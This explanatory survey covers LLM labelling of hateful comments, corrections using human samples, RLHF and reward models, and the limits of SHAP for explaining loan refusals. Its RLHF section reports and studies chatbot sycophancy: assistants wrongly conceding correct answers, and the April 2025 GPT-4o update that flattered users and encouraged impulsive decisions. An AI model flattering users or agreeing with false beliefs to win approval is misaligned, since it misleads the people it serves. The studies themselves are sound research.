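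Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 in the second pilot and 0.43 in the main round. The two questions may not fully account for this level of agreement, because the researchers also recruited new workers and dropped two after a qualification test, one for disagreeing with the rest.

Asking two questions instead of one also helped GPT-5.2. It labeled 30.2% of the pool anti-immigrant with one question and 21.8% with two, close to the 21.7% in the human test set. Its agreement with the test labels rose from 77.3% to 84.4%. For classifiers trained on 3,800 labels, the two-question version improved macro-F1 by 0.018 to 0.050, but the difference shrank or reversed when they trained on the whole pool.

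Hakimi and colleagues think the single question led the model to take a shortcut and flag any comment that combined immigration vocabulary with a negative tone. But the two prompts also differed in wording. The one-question prompt explicitly counted opposition to immigration *policies* as anti-immigrant, so the model may have been following its instructions when it flagged some of the extra comments. Anyone replacing human annotators with a model should compare its instructions with the annotators' line by line.

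### Confident mistakes

Classifiers trained on model labels were more confident in their mistakes than those trained on human labels. With human labels, classifiers made 2–14% of their mistakes with confidence above 90%, depending on the encoder. When a model labeled the whole pool, the share was 11–30% with GPT-5.2 labels and 21–39% with Qwen3.5 labels. Human labels produced the lowest share on every encoder.

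This weakens the common arrangement in which a filter handles high-confidence cases and sends the rest to people. Suppose reviewers see every comment on which the filter is less than 90% confident, and the filter makes 200 mistakes. At the rates for ModernGBERT, about 28 of those mistakes would bypass the reviewers if the filter had been trained on human labels, and about 59 if it had been trained on GPT-5.2's. Even if the filter trained on GPT-5.2's labels made only 180 mistakes, about 53 would get past. The reviewers' queue may look shorter and easier even though they never see these errors.

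The source of the labels may not be the only reason for the difference in confidence. The comparison is between 24,774 model labels and 3,800 human ones, and the larger training set could itself make a classifier more confident. Either way, the operator of such a filter should also have people check a random sample of the confident cases.

### Border control

People and the models disagreed widely about comments on border control, which the overall scores did not show. People labelled 33% of these 51 comments anti-immigrant, while GPT-5.2 labelled 82% and Qwen3.5 labelled 88%. Neither switching to the one-question prompt nor turning off Qwen3.5's reasoning solved the problem. In many of the wrongly flagged comments, people were attacking politicians or decisions. For example, one commenter asked who had caused the 2015 border opening. Other commenters only observed that the border had been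 protected before.

The human figure is uncertain too. On the 13 border comments in the test set, the crowdworkers agreed barely more often than chance would predict. The guidelines may also have contributed to the gap between the models and people, since they listed demands for stricter borders as a sign of negative portrayal, and the models may have applied that rule more literally. However, the expert, like the crowd, flagged fewer comments than Qwen3.5. The expert and Qwen3.5 disagreed on 29 of the 120 relabelled comments, and in 26 of those cases only Qwen3.5 had flagged the comment.

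The classifiers trained on model labels showed the same pattern. Border comments' share of their false alarms was four to five times the topic's share of the test set, compared with 2.4 times for classifiers trained on human labels. Yet removing the topic from the test set changed macro-F1 by at most 0.004, because it made up only about 1% of the set. A platform that looked only at the overall score could adopt such a classifier as a filter without learning that it suppresses ordinary arguments about border policy.

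### When a model can replace an annotator

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for deciding whether to switch to model labels. It uses items that at least three people have labelled. The test repeatedly draws a random set of items with, say, three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and compares agreement before and after. At the default setting, the model passes if the test can rule out a rise in disagreement of more than 10%. With a human alpha of 0.43, as in the TikTok study's main round, disagreement (1 − alpha) is 0.57 and may rise to 0.627, so alpha must stay above 0.373.

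Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 35% of 201 pairings, and in 47% when each used its best prompt. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task, and about 100 items were often enough to find out. However, a model that made the same mistakes as the annotators, such as misreading a dialect, would pass.

A small set of careful expert labels can still be better training data than a much larger set of model labels. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) had two specialists label tweets as relevant or irrelevant to security analysts. The specialists' kappa was 0.89, and the researchers discarded the tweets on which they disagreed. Classifiers trained on 1,497 of these labels beat classifiers trained on 11,451 labels from Llama-3.3-70B on all four encoders. The margin was small,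 with the model-trained classifiers reaching about 98% of the F1 score of the expert-trained ones, but adding the model's labels to the expert labels lowered the score on three encoders. The result probably differs from the TikTok one in large part because these human labels came from specialists who agreed, though the models and tasks differed too.

For some material, no available model is accurate enough to use as it is. Pizzorno (2026), in *Correction as Annotation*, found that none of five available Latin models could usably analyse the grammar of household inventories from medieval Marseille, which mix Latin with Occitan. After an expert spent 33 hours correcting one model's output on 1,804 sentences, the share of words that the model both placed correctly in the sentence structure and gave the right grammatical label had risen from 48% to 92%. In easier cases, people may only need to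 supply examples for the prompt. *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2026) found that when a model marked names and similar terms in text, 75 to 100 human-labelled examples gave most of the benefit of adding examples.

### Correcting model labels with a human sample

Researchers also use labels to draw conclusions, such as whether hostility is more common under one party's videos than another's. Labels that are accurate overall can still mislead researchers if the errors are concentrated in one party or topic. Someone who compared topics using GPT-5.2's labels would judge border-control comments to be far more hostile than someone who used the crowdworkers' labels would.

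Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. Even the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, most often by missing a real effect. High agreement among human annotators did not predict a lower risk of wrong conclusions. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but a more accurate model can still make clustered errors.

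A small random sample of human labels can correct the result. In *prediction-powered inference*, which Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out for planning studies, the estimate of an average is

θ̂ = (mean of the model's labels over the whole pool) + (mean of human label minus model label over the sample)

Suppose a model flags 30% of 25,000 comments as hostile. People label a random 500 and find 105 (21%) hostile, while the model flagged 155 (31%) of the same 500. The model overcounts by 10 points in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 30 − 10 = 20%. Without the correction, a standard 95% interval would be narrow but wrong, running from about 29.4% to 30.6%.

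The model's labels also reduce the number of human labels needed. A refined version of the correction weights the model's labels, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight, even when the model is biased. With the best weight and a large pool, the proportion of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the model's labels and people's. If 20% of comments are hostile, and the model catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 15% of the rest, the squared correlation is 0.43, so about 570 human labels give the same precision as 1,000 would without the model. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping the model's probability for each possible label, instead of only its top choice, can make such corrections more efficient.

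The number of human labels does not have to grow with the number of comments. The same 500 labels could correct an estimate for 25 million comments almost as precisely as one for 25,000, provided the labelled comments were drawn at random from the larger pool. Correcting estimates this way is therefore one of the few forms of human checking that remain practical at large volumes. But it corrects only the total, so it does not help a person whose comment the filter wrongly removed.

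People can check some kinds of comments more often than others, but the researcher has to know each comment's chance of selection. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, describe a related method that weights each checked item by the inverse of that chance, so an item with a 5% chance counts 20 times. Labels from active learning usually cannot be used this way, because picking the 50 most uncertain comments gives all the others no chance of selection in that round, including those the model labeled confidently but wrongly.

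The human checkers also make mistakes. Chew and Williams have an expert rule on a random part of the human sample, use those rulings to correct the other human labels, and then use the corrected labels to adjust the model's. In their simulations, this reduced the error by 10–17% compared with using the expert's rulings alone.

Baumann and colleagues found that correction brought false positives down towards the intended 5%, but missed real effects up to 60 percentage points more often than uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels did. Using 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to about 10%, compared with 30–40% for the uncorrected mixtures. With 1,000 human labels, using no model labels gave the fewest wrong conclusions on average, at about 20%.

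These methods assume each item has one right answer. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) instead estimate a separate average for each group of people, and collect more human labels from groups whose ratings the model predicts badly. They tested this on ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were, treating each age group's average in the full dataset as its true value. When GPT-5.2 rated the comments without examples or correction, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 12% of the time, averaged over three age groups. With correction, the intervals contained it 95% of the time.

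## Preference labels and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can't train a chatbot's manner with category labels like those used for comments in the last two sections, because no single reply is correct when someone asks whether their poem is any good. Instead, they show people two replies and ask which is better. They train a second model to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to write replies that the second model scores highly. This is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, based partly on users' ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

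### From two replies to a reward

The second model is a *reward model*. It takes a message and a reply and gives the reply a score, r. The gap between two scores determines how likely a person is to choose one reply over the other:

P(first reply chosen) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

Equal scores mean a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 means that the model expects people to choose the first reply about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Developers fit the scores by reducing the model's average loss on the choices people made:

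loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the first reply scores 1 point higher than the second and the person chose it, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the person chose the second, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training narrows the gap between the scores. When 73 of 100 people choose the first reply, a gap of 1 gives the lowest average loss. The scores therefore come to reflect how often people prefer one kind of reply to another.

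In the reinforcement learning stage, the chatbot writes replies to new messages, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers also subtract a penalty that grows as the chatbot drifts from its starting point, because a chatbot optimized too heavily for the reward model's score may score well in ways nobody intended. People don't look at these replies. Their earlier choices affect the chatbot only through the reward model, so a fixed set of comparisons can shape any number of replies.

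### Forty contractors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the people who trained InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, after a screening test that measured, among other things, how often candidates agreed with the researchers. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey about themselves, three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

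The contractors ranked four to nine replies to each message, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. They agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. If people choosing at random would agree half the time, that is a kappa of about 0.45, similar to the agreement among the crowdworkers who labelled the TikTok comments. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons, so the data seldom show where people disagreed.

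A second group of labellers, who had produced no training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did, so InstructGPT had learned more than the quirks of its trainers. But measuring agreement cannot reveal a taste that all the labellers share, just as it could not reveal a shared misreading of dialect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that people who work under the same conditions may pick up the same bias from those conditions.

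OpenAI told its labellers to reward replies that admitted uncertainty, which gave them a shared preference for hedging. InstructGPT then hedged even on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the reward model had learned the labellers' preference. OpenAI also told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness during training, although the researchers reversed that order for the final evaluation.

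### A taste for agreement

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to side with the user even when the user is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one test they challenged the assistants' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions.

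To find out whether labels encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's public preference data. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and used the features to predict which reply people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but the effect was small. No single feature changed a reply's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. People also favored truthful replies.

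Labellers may also be unable to tell which reply is right. Sharma and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose between a reply that corrected a misconception and explained why it was wrong, and a persuasive reply that endorsed it. The workers, who could not look anything up, usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. On the hardest ones, the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsing reply higher 45% of the time.

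Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, argue that human labels deserve less of the blame, because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They graded replies in three public datasets for how far they agreed with the user:

| Dataset | Who chose | Chosen reply more agreeable | Chosen reply less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% |
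| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a site that compares models | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% |

In the remaining pairs, the two replies were equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user's claim was valid. But when users made false claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. How annotators are recruited and what they are asked may therefore matter more than any universal liking for flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these labels, so they measured the preference for agreement but not its effect on a chatbot.

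### How optimisation enlarges a small preference

Even a slight preference in the labels can have a large effect, because reinforcement learning pushes towards whatever scores higher. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for an idealised form of the training. In the simplest case, where all agreeing replies have one score and all correcting replies another, the result is

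new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × gap)

Here β measures how strongly training optimizes for reward. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its replies, and 55% of labellers prefer the agreeing reply to the correction. The reward model learns to score the agreeing reply higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With β = 1, agreement rises from 20% to 23%. With β = 10, it rises to 65%, although the labellers' preference has not changed.

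Under the same formula, amplification is weak if the chatbot rarely agrees with the false belief before training. A chatbot that agrees only 0.1% of the time would still agree less than 1% of the time after the stronger training. If labellers prefer corrections, the gap is negative and training makes the chatbot less sycophantic.

Shapira and colleagues tested this with questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or objected to the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. As the researchers selected the highest-scoring reply from a larger number of candidates, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others.

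This fits the mixed results Sharma and colleagues found for Claude 2. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning, but selecting high-scoring replies reduced others. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human comparisons cannot be its only source.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when people judge replies to their own messages, since someone with a mistaken belief will tend to reward a reply that repeats it. A chatbot's thumbs-up button collects labels from users judging replies to their own messages.

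### The April update

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April 2025 and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether replies are correct, safe or liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data.

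Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, if the main signal favours a correction by 1 point and the thumbs signal favours agreement by 2, then weights of 80% and 20% leave the correction ahead by 0.4. At 60% and 40%, agreement is ahead by 0.2, so training starts to favour agreement.

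Memory may have contributed too. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models with invented user profiles. Placing a matching profile just before the user's message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

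Before release, OpenAI ran the update through automated tests, safety evaluations, a trial with a small number of users and hands-on sessions with its own experts. The automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new version. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some experts said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several were concerned about its changed tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and the users' approval and chose to release the update, a decision it called "the wrong call" a week later.

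Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported a stronger version of the warning in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. In that case, the people making the decision may have seen a vague complaint about tone even though their colleagues had already identified the problem.

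OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

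The restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not restore an older version because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### Two loops, two failures

Users and experts both took part in the process, but each group lacked a different condition for effective oversight. Users had power because their ratings helped train the model and their approval in the trial decided its release. They could see each reply and say whether they liked it, but they found it much harder to judge whether the reply was true or whether months of such replies would do them good. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

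The trial was a poor check on the new signal because it measured much the same thing. OpenAI judged the trial by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and four employees told the Times that people who had the new version were more likely to come back daily. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on a test that counts approval, and a larger trial would only have measured that approval more precisely.

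The experts had the experience to recognise the fault, but their doubts could not stop the release. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and a flattering personality was not grounds for blocking one. In Baum and Laux's terms, the experts were not a gate, because the update could go out without their approval.

Overruling the testers was less reckless than it now looks. A few people's unease is weak evidence against a trial in which users preferred the new version, and OpenAI's accounts include no record of how often such unease had been justified before. A company that held back every update its testers disliked would hold back some good ones. The better response to a vague warning is to investigate its cause, for example by testing directly for sycophancy. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

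OpenAI announced these changes to its launch process:

- Problems with personality, reliability, deception or made-up facts can block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the user trial looks good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the checks before release.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and lists their known limitations.

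The first rule gives the experts' doubts the weight they lacked in April, but the decision still rests with a company that benefits when people use ChatGPT more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT sent staff a message linked to a list of goals, including raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

Some users also sincerely liked the old manner, and their preference lasted. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, but brought GPT-4o back after enough paying users objected. The company retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). The Decoder reported that more than 20,000 people signed petitions about the retirement. Measuring preferences better would not settle this conflict, because a user may accurately report wanting a kind of reply that is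 bad for them.

### Replacing the comparers

After the withdrawal, experts told Fortune (2025) that small fixes would not be enough and that developers would have to change how they train models. One possible change is *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), in which a language model makes the comparisons, often guided by written principles. RLAIF was already in use by 2023, when Anthropic trained Claude 2's reward model on people's judgements of helpfulness and an AI's judgements of harmlessness.

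In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a human-labelled example at about $1.30 and an AI-labelled one at one or two cents, including the cost of generating the conversation. They trained three small open models on each kind of data, using a method that learns directly from preference pairs without a separate reward model. For general helpfulness, a few hundred dollars of AI-labelled data produced most of the possible improvement, and spending more added little. Human-labelled data became competitive only at $13,000, when it beat the best AI-labelled result for two of the three models. For summarising, human-labelled data never matched the AI-labelled data.

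Another AI model judged these results. On samples of 50 comparisons per task, it agreed with two human checkers 66–78% of the time, about as often as the checkers agreed with each other. That is reasonable agreement, but some of the advantage for AI labels could come from preferences that the AI labeller and the AI judge share.

AI judges can reward flattery too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model on criteria that promoted either one of 20 values or its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, copies trained on the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies, compared with 36.9% for those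 trained on the opposites. The gap had been 0.3 points after ten steps. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, and 20 randomly chosen values had no consistent effect.

One advantage of written criteria is that people can read them. A preference for agreement is hard to spot in thousands of separate choices, but anyone reviewing the social harmony criteria could notice the line about factual errors and delete it. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) describes this as a shift from overseeing annotators to auditing the text of the principles. The text doesn't get longer as the number of comparisons grows, so people can review it carefully at any volume, though someone still has to check how the AI judge applies it.

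By 2026, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, AI models wrote most of the example replies that chatbots learn to imitate, because they write better than most people can at that scale. AI had replaced people less completely in comparing replies. Academic studies find that AI preference labels work about as well as human ones, but the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

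Lambert writes in lecture slides on the same subject that human data start progress at the frontier and synthetic data then extend it. People also check that AI judges' scores match human opinion, and in fields such as medicine, experts write the rubrics that the judges apply. A program can often check answers in mathematics and code, so developers can train on correctness without asking anyone which reply they prefer, but no such program exists for tone.

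## Explaining a refused loan: feature attribution as an audit tool

Explanations are for people who want to check what a model decided. Suppose a bank's model predicts that a loan applicant has a 0.55 risk of default, and the bank refuses the loan. The applicant wants to know whether the bank had its facts right and what would have led to approval. The bank's reviewer, who can overturn the refusal, needs to know whether the model is wrong about this person. A regulator needs to know whether the bank treats its applicants lawfully.

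The regulator is looking for a pattern across decisions, which accurate explanations of single decisions can leave hidden. The US Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending, as PYMNTS reported in *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A bank could truthfully give "rental history" as the reason for a thousand refusals, and no single letter would show that most went to one ethnic group. To find that out, an auditor has to compare refusal rates between groups, or change one input in thousands of applications and count how many decisions change.

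### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

*Feature attribution* divides a model's output among its inputs. One of the most common methods, SHAP, uses the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among members who contribute unequally. In a loan decision, the inputs are the team members, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction.

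Suppose the model uses only two inputs, income and arrears (overdue payments on earlier debts), and makes these predictions:

| | No arrears | Arrears |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Low income | 0.175 | 0.55 |

Half of all applicants have a low income, and one in five is in arrears regardless of income. The average prediction is therefore 0.20. The refused applicant has a low income and is in arrears, which puts their prediction 0.35 above the average. The method has to divide this difference between income and arrears.

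The Shapley calculation starts with the model's average prediction when only one of the two facts is known. For someone with a low income, this is the average over people with and without arrears: 0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.175 = 0.25. For someone in arrears, it is the average over the two income levels: 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.40. How much each fact adds depends on which comes first, so its Shapley value is the average over both orders.

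| Order | Income adds | Arrears add |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05 | 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30 |
| Arrears first | 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Income receives 0.10 and arrears 0.25, which add up to 0.35. For a model with n inputs, the value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the average prediction when only those inputs are known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

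A model with 20 inputs has more than a million possible subsets of those inputs, so software usually estimates SHAP values from a sample of them. SHAP needs only the model's inputs and outputs, while some tools for auditing language models need access to the models' internals.

Auditors can also summarise attributions over many applicants, usually by averaging their absolute values. If income's attribution is +0.10 for half the applicants and −0.10 for the rest, the plain average is zero even though income affects everyone. The summary shows which inputs the predictions depend on, but it doesn't show whether the bank refuses one group more often than another.

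### What would have led to approval

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different decision. Suppose the bank approves anyone with a predicted risk below 0.30. This applicant then has two counterfactual explanations, because the predicted risk would have been 0.175 without the arrears, or 0.25 with a higher income.

The Shapley values don't show this. A higher income would lower the applicant's predicted risk by 0.30, but someone who subtracted income's Shapley value of 0.10 from 0.55 would expect a risk of 0.45, which is still far too high. A low income adds only 0.05 to the risk of someone with no arrears and 0.30 to the risk of someone who has them. Income's Shapley value averages over both cases, but only the second applies to this applicant.

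Counterfactuals have their own weaknesses. A model with 20 inputs may allow hundreds of them, and the bank chooses which to report. Some are changes nobody could make, such as being ten years younger. Counterfactuals also describe the current model, which the bank may have replaced by the time the applicant applies again. And if the applicant clears the arrears by borrowing elsewhere, other inputs change too.

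Neither kind of explanation shows whether the prediction was right. An applicant may spot that the arrears belong to someone else with the same name. If the facts are correct, a reviewer still needs other evidence to judge whether they justify a risk of 0.55.

### Filling in what is missing

To work out what income contributes when arrears are unknown, SHAP has to fill in the arrears from somewhere. The example drew them from all applicants, but a bank could choose another comparison group and get different attributions from the same model:

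| Comparison group | Average prediction | Income | Arrears |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Higher income, no arrears | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.25 |
| Low income only | 0.25 | 0 | 0.30 |

Each row correctly explains why the applicant's prediction is higher than that group's average. In the last row, income has an attribution of zero because everyone in the group has the same low income as the applicant. A reader could easily conclude that income didn't matter, although a higher income would have turned the refusal into an approval.

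Correlated inputs cause another difficulty. If low earners are much more likely to be in arrears, filling in missing values at random creates applicants who hardly exist. The alternative is to draw those values only from people who resemble the applicant in the known ones. But *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites work showing that this can give a large attribution to an input the model ignores. Suppose the bank's files also record whether a debt collector has called, which is true of exactly those applicants who are in arrears. The model doesn't use this record, yet the record would receive half of the attribution that arrears had before. In an audit for discrimination, a model that never uses ethnicity could appear to rely on it, so the auditor has to know how the software filled in the missing values.

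### When methods disagree

An analyst who runs a second attribution method on the same refusal may get a different explanation. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Twenty-two of them almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee recalled a refused loan in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another.

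The researchers then ran six methods on several models and datasets and compared which inputs each method ranked highest, in what order, and whether each input pushed the prediction up or down. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 inputs, than on COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants with seven. Krishna and colleagues suggest that more inputs leave more room for different rankings. Some of the agreement on COMPAS is also unavoidable, because even two methods that picked their top five from seven inputs at random would share at least three, or 60%.

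Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. Some measure how the prediction responds to a tiny change in an input, while SHAP divides the gap between the prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. The danger is that a bank with six methods can report whichever explanation suits it.

Practitioners had no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies each compared five pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions. In 68% of cases, they judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. In 86% of their responses about how they resolved such conflicts, they described an arbitrary rule, such as relying on a favourite method, or said they did not know.

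*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different feature attribution methods agree on how to explain their decisions. This would make the explanations somewhat less confusing for analysts, but the methods could agree and still be wrong, just as annotators who share a prejudice can agree on the wrong label.

### What an attribution cannot predict

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that SHAP attributions can mislead people who use them as advice. If income raised the predicted risk, people often assume that earning more would lower it, which can be wrong. The result applies to any attribution method that is complete and linear. *Completeness* means that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. *Linearity* means that if a model adds up separate scores for each input, the method treats each input on its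 own.

Suppose two models use income as their only input. Both predict 0.55 for an applicant and average 0.20 over all applicants. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the prediction minus the average, so income receives 0.35 in both models. Near this applicant's income, however, the prediction falls as income rises in the first model and rises in the second. The attribution therefore doesn't show whether a higher or lower income would help the applicant.

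Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any input if the type of model is flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are. Someone who relies only on the attribution therefore has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing. In the terms used for medical tests, the guaranteed sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1, which guessing achieves.

This is a worst-case result, and a bank's actual model might behave better. The researchers therefore trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets, including one of credit approvals. They used the attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, then changed the input by up to 10% of its range to check. SHAP did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods based only on small changes to the applicant's data sometimes did much better on tabular data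 like a bank's, but they also failed in many cases.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a similar impossibility for much simpler functions, with only one group of correlated inputs, and proposes attributing predictions to groups instead. In the loan example, the baseline is an applicant with a higher income and no arrears. Relative to that baseline, a low income alone adds 0.05, arrears alone add 0.125, and the two together add 0.425, so 0.25 of the increase comes from the combination. The Shapley value splits that 0.25 equally between the two inputs, but a grouped attribution could report it separately.

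The most reliable way to learn what a change would do is to make the change and run the model again. The bank needs only one extra prediction to answer a specific question, such as whether clearing the arrears would have brought approval. Broader guarantees require more predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that it takes roughly 20,000 to check, with more than 90% sensitivity, whether small changes in ten inputs can shift a well-behaved model's output by more than 1%. That figure rises exponentially with the number of inputs. A bank can run many such checks, but an applicant usually can't run the model.

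### Models people can read

A lender could avoid these problems by using a model that needs no separate explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. An explanation that is simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, since otherwise it could replace the model. Rudin also disputed that interpretable models have to be less accurate, especially on structured data whose inputs have clear meanings. Loan applications are data of this kind, and a scorecard that gives points for each answer is a familiar interpretable model.

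The usual reply is that complex models often predict better, and Krishna and colleagues give this as the reason for the interest in explaining them afterwards. Small gains can matter in lending. If a complex model cut the default rate from 5% to 4.8% on 100,000 loans, 200 fewer borrowers would default. A short list of inputs can also leave out something important about an unusual applicant.

Rudin's position seems stronger for loans than for images or text, where single pixels and words mean little on their own. A bank can train a simple model and a complex one and compare their accuracy. If they are almost equally accurate, the bank has little reason to accept a model whose refusals it can't reliably explain. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also supports using simple models, because most attribution methods describe a linear model correctly.

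### Do explanations help people catch errors?

A model that people can read may still be hard to check. Krishna and colleagues cite a series of experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's inner workings and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for both groups. People who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at anticipating its predictions, but they didn't follow them more closely. When the model made a large mistake, those who could see how it worked were less able to notice and correct it. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

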